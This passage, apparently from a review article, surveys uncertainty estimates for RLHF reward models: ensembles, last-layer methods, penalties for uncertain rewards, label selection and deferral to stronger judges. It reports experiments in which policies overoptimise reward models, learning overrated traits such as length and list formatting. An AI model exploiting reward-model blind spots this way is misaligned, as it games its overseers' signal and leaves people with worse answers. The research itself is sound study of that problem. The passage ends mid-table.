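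For example, suppose each answer's representation is a two-dimensional vector of length 1, with 100 training answers along the first axis and one along the second. With $\lambda = b = 1$, a new answer along the first axis has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10, and one along the second has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Engineers compute $M^{-1}$ once, before reinforcement learning starts. Computing the uncertainty of each new answer then takes about 34 million operations, compared with 7 trillion for running the reward model itself. The formula also avoids the sampling error of a five-member ensemble.

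Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter reward model, using a 13-billion-parameter model in place of human judgement. The uncertainty estimate generally rose as the gap between the two models' scores grew during training. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly the same size in total as the reward model, tracked the gap less well. On a summarisation dataset, the ensemble's uncertainty didn't rise steadily with the gap, even with five members instead of three.

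The last-layer method relies on the network's representation of an answer, so it gives a strange answer low uncertainty if the network represents it in nearly the same way as an ordinary one. A full ensemble can in principle catch some of these failures, because its members may represent the same answer differently. The theorem behind the last-layer method also assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves a constant error term that the method's uncertainty formula doesn't estimate.

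Epinets, which are small add-on networks, combine features of both approaches. Osband and colleagues designed them to take the main network's representation and one or more random numbers, and output a small correction to the main network's prediction. Different random inputs give different corrections, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. The main network runs only once, so even a hundred corrections take little extra compute. Using the same random input for several answers also gives joint predictions, which separate error bars don't provide. But like a last layer, an epinet can use only the information that the main network's representation preserves.

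Weight averaging can substitute for an ensemble's accuracy but not for its uncertainty estimates. Engineers train several models from the same starting point and average their parameters into one, so they train every model but run only the averaged one. Hahami and colleagues note that this gains robustness but loses the distribution of scores, since there are no longer separate models whose scores can be compared.

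Repeated sampling needs no extra training, but ten samples take roughly ten times as much generation as one. It works on language models that write out a verdict and on the policy's own answers, but not on a standard reward model, which gives the same score each time it reads the same answer. Sampling the policy may require less additional generation, because many training methods already generate several answers to each prompt. Repeated sampling measures how consistently one model answers, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

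A probe avoids repeated runs. It is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input and predicts, for instance, whether the answer is wrong. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000 operations, and the network has already computed those numbers. Most of the work comes earlier, when developers collect examples of right and wrong answers to train the probe. They could instead train it to predict how much repeated samples would disagree, so that the sampling happens during training rather than in everyday use. Either way, the probe may fail on inputs unlike its training examples, which are often the ones where a developer most needs a warning.

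### One larger model instead

The money for an ensemble could instead pay for a single larger model. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compares the two options for image classifiers. One test paired an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network that had nearly the same Brier score. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on a newly collected test set.

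Abe and colleagues also examined why ensembles disagree more on unfamiliar images. Each member's forecast is less certain on such images, and members disagree more when their forecasts are uncertain. Among images with the same average single-model uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar data. An ensemble's disagreement therefore added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar beyond what a single model's probabilities contained.

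This comparison matched models on performance, not on compute, so it doesn't settle which option uses compute more efficiently. The paper leaves that choice to practical considerations and notes that training a single model to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. The result is also hard to apply to reward models. An image classifier's probabilities give some indication of how uncertain its prediction is, but a reward model scores a single answer without giving a probability. For a pair of answers, even a larger model's preference probability wouldn't show whether people disagree about which is better or the model lacks the knowledge to judge.

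Later work on language models is more favourable to ensembles, at least for predicting text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that, with limited data and unlimited computing power, averaging many models of a fixed size would eventually reach a lower loss than making one model ever larger. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that ensembles also beat larger single models when both were trained repeatedly on a fixed collection of web text with the same compute, measured as parameters times tokens. Larger single models reached their lowest loss after fewer passes through the data (6 for the largest, compared with 21 for the smallest), while ensembles could benefit from more passes.

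Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this advantage should grow with scale. They divide a language model's avoidable error into a visible part, which averaging the ensemble removes, and an invisible part, which remains. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. For the Qwen models, making the members ten times larger cuts the visible part by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%. If 10% of the avoidable error were visible before that increase, about 14% would be visible after it. They conclude that ensembles become competitive with a single model of the same total size as scale increases.

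In the same example, disagreement among the ensemble's members does not directly measure 86% of the avoidable error, even after the tenfold increase. The exact percentage is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle.

None of these language-model studies tests reward models. Human comparisons are scarce, so reward modelling may resemble the limited-data setting in which ensembles do well. However, members fine-tuned from one base model are much less diverse than members trained separately. The closest test at a similar total size is by Zhang and colleagues, who found that one 7-billion-parameter model with a last-layer uncertainty estimate beat three 3-billion-parameter models. The two setups differed in model size, uncertainty method and pretraining project, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ensembling.

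### How much of the neglect cost explains

Compute and memory requirements are a good explanation for why nobody runs near-exact Bayesian sampling on large reward models and why separately pretrained ensembles are rare. They may also have discouraged researchers from starting work on uncertainty quantification when full ensembles were the obvious method. Memory is the most serious obstacle for small groups, since a team whose hardware barely fits one reward model and a policy can't add four more reward models.

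Cost explains much less of the neglect since 2024. By then, researchers had published shared heads, adapters and last-layer estimates for reward models, some of which add far less than 1% to the computation needed to score an answer. A large developer could also afford full copies of the reward model. Even in the example where the policy and the reward models were the same size, five copies increased the computation for reinforcement learning by about two thirds. With a larger policy, the increase was under a tenth.

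Methods that need less computing still have to be validated. Checking a last-layer estimate's accuracy on long agent logs requires trustworthy judgements of those logs, each of which may take an expert hours. The studies of reward models avoided most of this expense by using a larger model instead of people, but a larger model may share the smaller one's mistakes. The expense of expert judgements could deter researchers even if computing the estimates were free. Whether a developer should pay for validation or extra computing depends on how much the estimates improve the policy.

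## Experiments on penalising uncertain rewards during training

The most direct way to test whether uncertainty estimates improve a policy is to train one policy on ordinary reward scores and another on scores that are lowered when the reward estimate is uncertain, then compare their answers. The comparison needs a measure of true quality, and human judgement is too expensive to collect for every answer at every stage of training.

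### A large model in place of people

Researchers avoid that expense with an artificial test bed that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the human judges. It scores both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counts as preferred. The researchers train smaller "proxy" reward models on these preferences, optimise a policy against the proxies, and score the policy with the gold model. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is being overoptimised.

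In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this test bed to study ensembles. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Most ensembles had five members, all trained on the same preferences. The members differed only in the starting values of their scoring heads and the order of their training data. Because human judges often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the preference labels flipped at random.

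Coste and colleagues used two optimisation methods. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the policy unchanged but generates *n* answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. They generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the policy in many small steps.

### Three ways to combine five scores

An ensemble produces several scores for each answer, but training needs one number. The mean rule averages the members' scores, and the worst-case rule takes the lowest. The variance-penalised rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

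$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

where the designer chooses $\lambda$. Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and give response B scores of 4, 4, 4, 1 and −0.5.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | B |
| Worst case | 1.9 | −0.5 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.0 | 0.7 | A |

B has a variance of 3.6, compared with 0.004 for A. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ below about 0.14, B would still win.

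The two cautious rules prevent the policy from learning a bad answer if the three high scores for B are mistakes, but they make it give up a good one if B really deserves a 4. If all five members wrongly give B a 4, B wins under every rule, because its mean and lowest score are both 4 and its variance is zero.

### Gains in the test bed

With best-of-*n* sampling and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Reward scores have no natural zero, so these percentages don't measure how much better the answers were. The shape of the curves is more informative. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell if the ensemble used the mean rule, but not if it used the worst-case or variance-penalised rule.

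Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for diverging from the starting policy. This had no noticeable effect on the final gold score. With a single proxy, preventing overoptimisation took a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up noticeably worse. A divergence penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones, while an uncertainty penalty mainly discourages changes that the reward models disagree about.

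The ensemble's disagreement during PPO supports this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value under the mean rule, so the policy was moving towards answers the members disagreed on. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the variance grew by only about 20%.

The cautious rules also helped with the largest proxies, which were about the size of the policy. Performance improved noticeably from three ensemble members to four but hardly at all from four to five. This is somewhat surprising, because a variance estimate from five members is rough, and it suggests that the penalty doesn't have to be precise to be useful.

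The test bed favours ensembles in one respect, because it uses randomly flipped labels. What a reward model wrongly learns from these depends partly on chance, so the members can disagree about it. Human errors are often systematic. If the judges tend to choose the longer of two answers even when it is no better, all five members can learn the same preference for length.

### Human preferences and shared mistakes

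Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models trained on human data. They pretrained T5 language models five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that were factually consistent with a source document.

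The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest ones for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. The disagreement grew as reinforcement learning went on. A developer who checked only the models' accuracy on held-out comparisons would not have seen this disagreement.

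Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-*n* sampling to choose Reddit summaries, and a larger T5 reward model compared the chosen summaries with the starting policy's. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter reward models, with the ensembles' scores averaged:

| Reward | Share of summaries that beat the starting policy's |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
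| Five models pretrained separately | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble, but it takes far more compute than any other way of building a five-member ensemble. With reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common for single models and least common for separately pretrained ensembles, where it appeared only with the smallest reward models.

That last result partly reflects the choice of judge. The larger T5 model was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models it was checking, so it could share their mistakes and miss declines in quality. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those preferences, to compare answers. In those comparisons, ensembles still did better than single models, but more of the policies got worse as training pushed them further from their starting point.

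Some failures affected every member of the ensemble. In the human data for the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did their overlap with the original post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

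For example, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, so every member of the ensemble learned to associate length with quality. None had been trained on people's judgments of summaries twice as long, but all extrapolated in the same direction. Disagreement within an ensemble is a good guide to uncertainty about borderline cases, but it can be low for answers far outside the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues think dropout sampling and epinets may have the same weakness, and recommend methods that explicitly measure how far an answer is from the training data.

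The failure on factual consistency is different, because even a perfectly accurate reward could cause it. The reward measured only consistency with the source, so vague summaries could score well. A summary that gives no numbers, for example, can't get any wrong, but readers also want to learn something from it.

### Averaging or uncertainty

These experiments change two things at once, because an ensemble gives both a more accurate average score and an estimate of uncertainty. The mean rule uses only the average, so comparing it with the cautious rules shows how much the uncertainty estimate adds.

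Penalising uncertainty added little in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Differences between the rules were generally small, the plain mean was usually best or close to it, and the worst-case rule was the worst overall. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, which protects against one or two members that score an answer far too high. But the median for response B in the example above is 4, because three of the five members gave it a 4.

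Coste and colleagues found a larger benefit from penalising disagreement, especially with noisy labels. Their main results came from very small reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that cautious rules did slightly better on Reddit summaries at the smaller model sizes. The penalty may therefore help most when the reward models are weak, although Coste and colleagues still saw useful gains with 1.3-billion-parameter proxy reward models.

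The worst-case rule can also help when the probabilities it produces are poorly calibrated. Ahmed and colleagues put three scoring heads on one network and used the lowest score. The resulting preference probabilities did not match the real frequencies, because the rule is biased towards low scores. The researchers suggest that the rule works by making training more conservative in general. If so, part of the benefit that studies attribute to uncertainty comes from this general caution.

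This matters for the neglect of uncertainty quantification because someone who only wants a more accurate average doesn't need calibrated uncertainty. They can average five scores, or merge several models into one and discard the disagreement.

### Penalties from a single reward model

The last-layer method of Zhang and colleagues is closer to what Eisenstein and colleagues recommended, because its uncertainty estimate grows as an answer's internal representation gets further from those in the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models trained on human preferences. They combined GPT-4's verdicts with human labelling because the verdicts depended too much on the order of the two answers.

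They used the estimate in two ways. The simpler method lowers each answer's reward according to that answer's own uncertainty. The other, AdvPO, applies a single pessimistic assumption to all the answers together. Suppose the reward depends on one feature whose weight could be anything from −1 to 1, and the feature is +1 in one answer and −1 in another. Separate penalties lower both rewards by one point, but no single weight could do this, because any weight that lowers one reward raises the other by the same amount. AdvPO uses one weight for both answers, so it deducts nothing from their average.

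AdvPO also measures each reward relative to a reference answer, such as one people marked as good. The table gives the shares of comparisons that the first method won and lost. Ties make up most of the rest.

| Comparison | Assistant replies: won / lost | Reddit summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties vs ordinary PPO | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
| Separate penalties vs penalised ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 39.5% / 31.0% | 64% / 26% |
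| AdvPO vs ordinary PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| AdvPO vs PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO vs penalised ensemble of five low-rank adapters | 65.5% / 19.0% | 84% / 16% |

AdvPO's 57-point lead over ordinary PPO on Reddit summaries comes largely from the reference answers. When PPO gets them too, the lead falls to 16 points, which is the fairer measure of what the uncertainty estimate contributed. On assistant replies, where the reference answers varied in quality, the lead was about 10 points whether or not PPO had them.

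The smaller differences may be due to chance. Every percentage for assistant replies is a multiple of half a point, which suggests 200 comparisons. If so, separate penalties beat ordinary PPO by 67 to 54, a margin that two equally good methods could easily produce.

Penalising rewards using a poor uncertainty estimate may be worse than applying no penalty. AdvPO beat the ensemble of adapters by a wider margin than it beat ordinary PPO on both tasks, which suggests that the ensemble's penalty made the policy worse. This evidence is indirect, and Zhang and colleagues ran the adapter ensemble themselves as a rival to their own method. Zhai and colleagues, who developed the ensemble, report that it reduced overoptimisation and improved gold scores. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on another reward model design, cites a comparison in which adapters prevented overoptimisation better than separate heads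 on one network. These findings could all be true, since adapters could beat separate heads and still do worse than a good single reward model.

Zhai and colleagues also explain why the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can fail. This penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its original probability. If the policy has become less likely to give an answer than it was at the start, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. If the policy then generates that answer and the reward model overrates it, the bonus encourages the mistake, while an uncertainty penalty would still count against it if the reward model's uncertainty were high.

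### Fewer bad outcomes at the same average

A penalty that made training more predictable could also be useful, even if it didn't improve the average policy. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested this by multiplying the penalty for moving away from the starting policy by the variance of the reward. The policy then has to stay close to its starting point where the reward is uncertain, but can change freely elsewhere.

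In one illustration, the rewards of three options are known with different precision. A policy that ignores these differences has a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that takes them into account.

The main experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, against an ensemble of ten 2-billion-parameter reward models. An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the true score. Training was repeated 80 times using the ensemble's variance and 80 times without it. The average true score was 0.34 with the variance and 0.31 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the share of policies that ended up scoring below the starting policy was 5% with the variance, compared with 29% without. For a developer who can afford only one training run, that reduction could matter more than a slightly higher average.

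Six further tests used larger policies but are much less informative. Banerjee and colleagues asked a language model to rate the aesthetic value of a text by giving a range between 1 and 100. During training, they drew the reward at random from that range, and afterwards they treated its midpoint as the true reward. The errors were therefore not biased in either direction, and their exact size was available to the method, neither of which is true of real reward models.

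Even so, the benefit varied across the six tests. In the best one, the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 36% to 7%, but in three others it fell by only 5 to 7 percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues report these three reductions as statistically significant, but a standard test on two groups of 80 gives *p*-values of about 0.2. The average improvement over the starting policy was also tiny. If the scores follow a bell curve, the published figures imply it was at most about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale, whether or not training took the variance into account.

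### How large the penalty should be

Experimenters usually choose the size of the penalty by trial and error. Hahami and colleagues instead derive it from the training objective, and the penalty of variance divided by $2\beta$ is the special case for bell-shaped uncertainty. For an ensemble of $K$ members with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, their general formula is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

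The three rules turn out to be versions of this formula. As $\beta$ gets very large, it becomes the mean, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score. The variance-penalised rule, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, is an approximation for values in between. For responses A and B from the earlier example, the formulas give:

| $\beta$ | A, general formula | A, variance penalty | B, general formula | B, variance penalty |
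|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 1.99 | 1.99 | −0.10 | −4.70 |
| 0.01 | 1.92 | 1.80 | −0.48 | −177.50 |

The last row matters in practice because Coste and colleagues used 0.01 as the weight of the penalty for straying in their most successful PPO runs. At that weight, the general formula is almost the same as the worst-case rule, which Eisenstein and colleagues found inferior. The variance penalty would have $\lambda = 50$, while Coste and colleagues report using 0.1 and 0.5. The derivation gives these extreme numbers because it uses the same $\beta$ for the penalty for straying and for the strength of the pessimism. Hahami and colleagues accept that the two could differ, but the designer would then again have to choose a number by experiment.

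A second derivation in the same paper treats the probability that an answer is the best one as growing exponentially with its reward, then averages over the uncertainty. This gives nearly the same formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the reward. With $\beta = 1$, response B would get 3.51, well above its mean of 2.5. The mathematics therefore doesn't require pessimism. The case for it depends on the fact that, in training, a policy under pressure to score highly tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

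Hahami and colleagues offer theory but no new experiments. They recommend changing the labels as well as the rewards. Ordinary training records only which answer won, so a judge who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same label. Recording the judge's confidence and scoring it with a proper rule such as the Brier score would preserve the difference. They also mention more recent work that fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic or sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model.

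### Fresh labels and checkable answers

Instead of penalising uncertain rewards, a developer can keep rewards reliable by periodically collecting new human judgements of the policy's current answers and retraining the reward model on them. Once people have compared double-length summaries with shorter ones, for example, the reward model can learn that the extra length is unwelcome. New labels can therefore correct a mistake that all the members of an ensemble share, which no rule for combining their scores can do. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed while the policy changed, so their experiments leave open whether ensembles would still help if the reward models were retrained this way.

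When developers can check answers automatically, as with mathematics problems that have known answers, they don't need a learned reward model. The policy then can't gain by finding a style that a reward model overrates, and there are no uncertain reward model scores to penalise. As developers do more of this kind of training, they have less reason to invest in penalties for uncertain rewards.

But the checks used to assign rewards are often incomplete. Suppose a policy solves 1% of a set of hard programming problems, and the tests wrongly accept 5% of its incorrect programs. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 correct programs and 495 incorrect ones pass, so 83% of the rewarded programs are wrong. Rerunning the tests would give the same results, so disagreement would not reveal these errors, just as it does not when the members of an ensemble share a mistake. The developer would need to estimate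 how likely a passing program is to be wrong, which depends on how thorough the tests are and how hard the problems are for the policy.

No such check exists for the judgements that alignment researchers worry about most. Developers still need people or trained models to make those judgements, and both can be wrong in ways that nobody has measured. Checkable rewards have therefore reduced the importance of uncertainty about reward models much more for training a model to solve mathematics problems than for training it to behave well where nobody can verify the result.

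The experiments have also been small by the standards of current systems. The largest reward models trained to guide a policy had 7 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests at around 70 billion to future work. Google DeepMind and ByteDance, where most of Zhang's team worked, both train large commercial models, but their published experiments don't show that they use the method in their products. A developer deciding whether to adopt a penalty would have to weigh a modest and uneven gain in small models against the work of separately validating the uncertainty estimate.

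## Experiments on choosing data, exploring and deferring by uncertainty

Uncertainty estimates can also influence training without lowering any reward. A developer can use them to decide which answers people should compare, or which comparisons to send to a stronger judge. An AI agent can use them to decide when to ask for help, hand over to another model or stop.

In all of these uses, an uncertainty estimate that scores better doesn't guarantee a better outcome when someone acts on it, such as an agent completing more tasks. Researchers usually score an estimate by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An estimate could have a high AUROC and still be useless if nobody can correct the errors it helps find.

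### Choosing labels with an ensemble

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of human judgements a reward model needs. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. To build the ensemble, they copied one pretrained language model several times and gave each copy a new random final layer. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each copy on a different random half of a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

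Gleave and Irving then used the ensemble to choose its own training data. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random, used the ensemble to select one, and revealed its human label, until they had 4,096 labels. They tried three selection rules: pick the comparison on which the members disagreed most, the one with the least confident prediction, or the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest. None produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing at random.

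The least-confident rule probably failed because it mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. Choosing by disagreement should avoid this, but it didn't help either. To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and measured how far the ensembles' predictions were from them. An ensemble's variance correlated only weakly with its error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for 3 members and at most 0.36 for 42. Yet the ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated on the human data, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the problem.

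Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They suggest pretraining several models separately, but they didn't test this. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separately pretrained reward models make better ensembles. This supports the idea, although they measured the quality of chosen answers and not the choice of labels.

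The weak correlation may not be the whole explanation. If variance and error both followed bell curves, picking the highest-variance pair out of 16 would still give pairs with errors about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations above average. That should have helped at least a little if labels on those pairs were more informative. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that the pairs in their dataset may all have been about equally informative, in which case no rule for choosing pairs could have beaten random selection. They add that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

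### Exploring among new answers

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, let the system choose from newly written answers. Their reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model that they kept frozen. During training, a penalty pulled each network towards its own random starting values, which kept the ten from becoming too similar. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, works as follows:

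1. Gemini Nano writes 100 answers to a prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one of the ten networks at random and selects the answer that network scores highest.
3. It picks a network at random again and selects that network's favourite. If this is the same answer, it redraws up to 30 times, then takes a random answer.
4. A rater says which of the two answers is better.
5. After 32 prompts, the algorithm updates all ten networks and starts on the next batch.

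Double Thompson sampling therefore compares two answers when each has some chance of being the best. A rival method, infomax, compares the two answers whose preference probability varies most across the networks. Suppose six networks rank answer A first and four rank B first, while all ten rate C and D as terrible but differ sharply on which is worse. Double Thompson sampling will have the rater compare A and B. Infomax may have the rater compare C and D, although the result would never change which answer the system gives.

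Random sampling needed 30,000 comparisons to reach the quality that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. The best method without uncertainty estimates, which favoured answers with high predicted rewards, also needed far more comparisons than double Thompson sampling. Infomax did well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling because the two methods used an ensemble's uncertainty estimates differently.

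This result counts against a strong version of Gleave and Irving's explanation. The ten networks shared a whole frozen language model, not just its pretraining, and their disagreement was still useful. One likely reason for the different results is that Gleave and Irving measured accuracy over all kinds of pairs, while Dwaracherla and colleagues measured the quality of the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 100. That quality depends mainly on ranking the top few answers correctly, and double Thompson sampling uses its labels on those answers.

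The raters, however, were simulated. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the preferences and also judged the final answers. It was trained on human comparisons and agreed with about 75% of those held out for testing. But people, unlike the model, can get tired or confused, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that queries chosen only for being informative can be hard for them to answer. The tenfold saving might be smaller with human raters.

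Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied the approach to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained the policy as well as the reward model. With fewer than 20,000 simulated comparisons, they matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Only part of this gain comes from using uncertainty estimates. They also updated both models continuously as labels arrived, and added a small positive constant to each training signal, which stopped the policy from collapsing late in training. With these two changes but no uncertainty estimates, the system still did much better than ordinary RLHF.

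Asghari and colleagues compared the pair of answers whose preference probability had the greatest variance, which is essentially the infomax rule that underperformed in 2024. It may have worked better this time because the policy kept improving, so most of the answers it generated were worth comparing. For one prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the method selected "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison over "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing.

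They also predict a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, where ordinary RLHF would need a billion. The prediction comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, explains that an AI judge will often be weaker and cheaper than the system it oversees, so it needs to seek further guidance when it is unsure. The plan also warns that language models are "spotty at reporting their uncertainty".

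Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested deferring to a stronger model with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two answers directly. Its uncertainty estimate takes only one run of the model and grows as a pair's internal representation gets further from the training data. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before judging. As a control, they sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs. They used two sets of comparisons in which the better answer is known, RewardBench and the harder RM-Bench.

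| Test | Share referred | Accuracy, uncertain pairs referred | Accuracy, random pairs referred | Time, uncertain / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 / 149 s |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 / 208 s |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 / 361 s |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 / 541 s |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
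| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 / 625 s |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 / 1,093 s |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 / 1,979 s |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 / 2,615 s |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge uncertain pairs, so counting referrals slightly overstates the method's advantage, but the advantage remains when measured by time. On RewardBench, referring the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs gave about the same accuracy as referring 42.5% at random, in less than half the time.

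The gain from referral is roughly the share of pairs referred multiplied by the judge's lead in accuracy on those pairs. On RM-Bench, referring 44.1% of pairs raised accuracy by 13.9 points, so the judge, DeepSeek-R1, must have been about 32 points more accurate than the reward model on the referred pairs, compared with 20 points across all pairs. A useful uncertainty estimate therefore has to be high on pairs that the reward model gets wrong and the judge gets right. An estimate that was high mostly on pairs both models get wrong would have a good AUROC but produce little or no gain.

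Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a policy. Without referral, the policy scored 28.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Referring the most uncertain 18% of comparisons raised this to 29.8%, while referring a similar number at random gave 28.5%. They report no error bars, but referring 6.4% of comparisons at random gave 26.5%, which is 1.6 points below no referral. Occasional help from a more accurate judge is unlikely to make a policy worse, so that drop is probably chance, and the 1.7-point gain from uncertainty-based referral could be chance too. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the best uncertainty-based policy and the best randomly referred one tied at 7.71 out of 10.

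The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty estimates can make an evaluator more accurate for a given cost, but much weaker evidence that a policy trained with that evaluator will be noticeably better.

### Agents that hand over, ask or stop

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, gave an agent two language models. The small one proposes each action, and the large one takes over for that step if the small one is too uncertain. The uncertainty comes from the probabilities the small model assigned to the words of its proposed action. These are the results for 400 simulated household chores, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one:

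| Method | Chores completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 takes every step | 78.3% | $45 |
| Hand over when uncertain | 80.8% | $16 |
| Hand over at random | 77.0% | $14 |

Most of the saving comes from using the large model less often, since random handovers also cost far less than using GPT-5.2 throughout. Using the uncertainty estimate to decide when to hand over adds 3.8 points compared with random handovers. That lead could be due to chance in this one comparison, though Piatrashyn and colleagues report a benefit over random handovers for every combination of models and tasks they tried.

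In a preliminary test, the average entropy of the model's word choices was the best uncertainty score for spotting bad steps, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the chosen words were on average. Yet the agents generally did best with perplexity. On a second task, navigating a grid, handing over to GPT-5.2 based on entropy worked no better than handing over at random.

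The timing of handovers may matter as much as AUROC. In the household chores, most handovers came late, because the small model became more uncertain after it had gone wrong. A late handover can still succeed when the agent is looking for a misplaced mug, but it doesn't help if the agent has already deleted the wrong files.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a similar system that can also check or retry a step locally before calling a larger model. The paper selects its error predictor mainly by AUROC and calibration error on validation data, rather than by the agent's performance on the test tasks. This keeps the test fair, but the household experiment suggests that the predictor with the best scores may not produce the best-performing agent.

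Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, studied agents that can ask a person for missing information. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues scored the questions with Ask-F1, which combines the share of gaps the agent resolved with the share of its questions that were relevant. These are the results for the software tasks, where a pass means success in at least one of three attempts:

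| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
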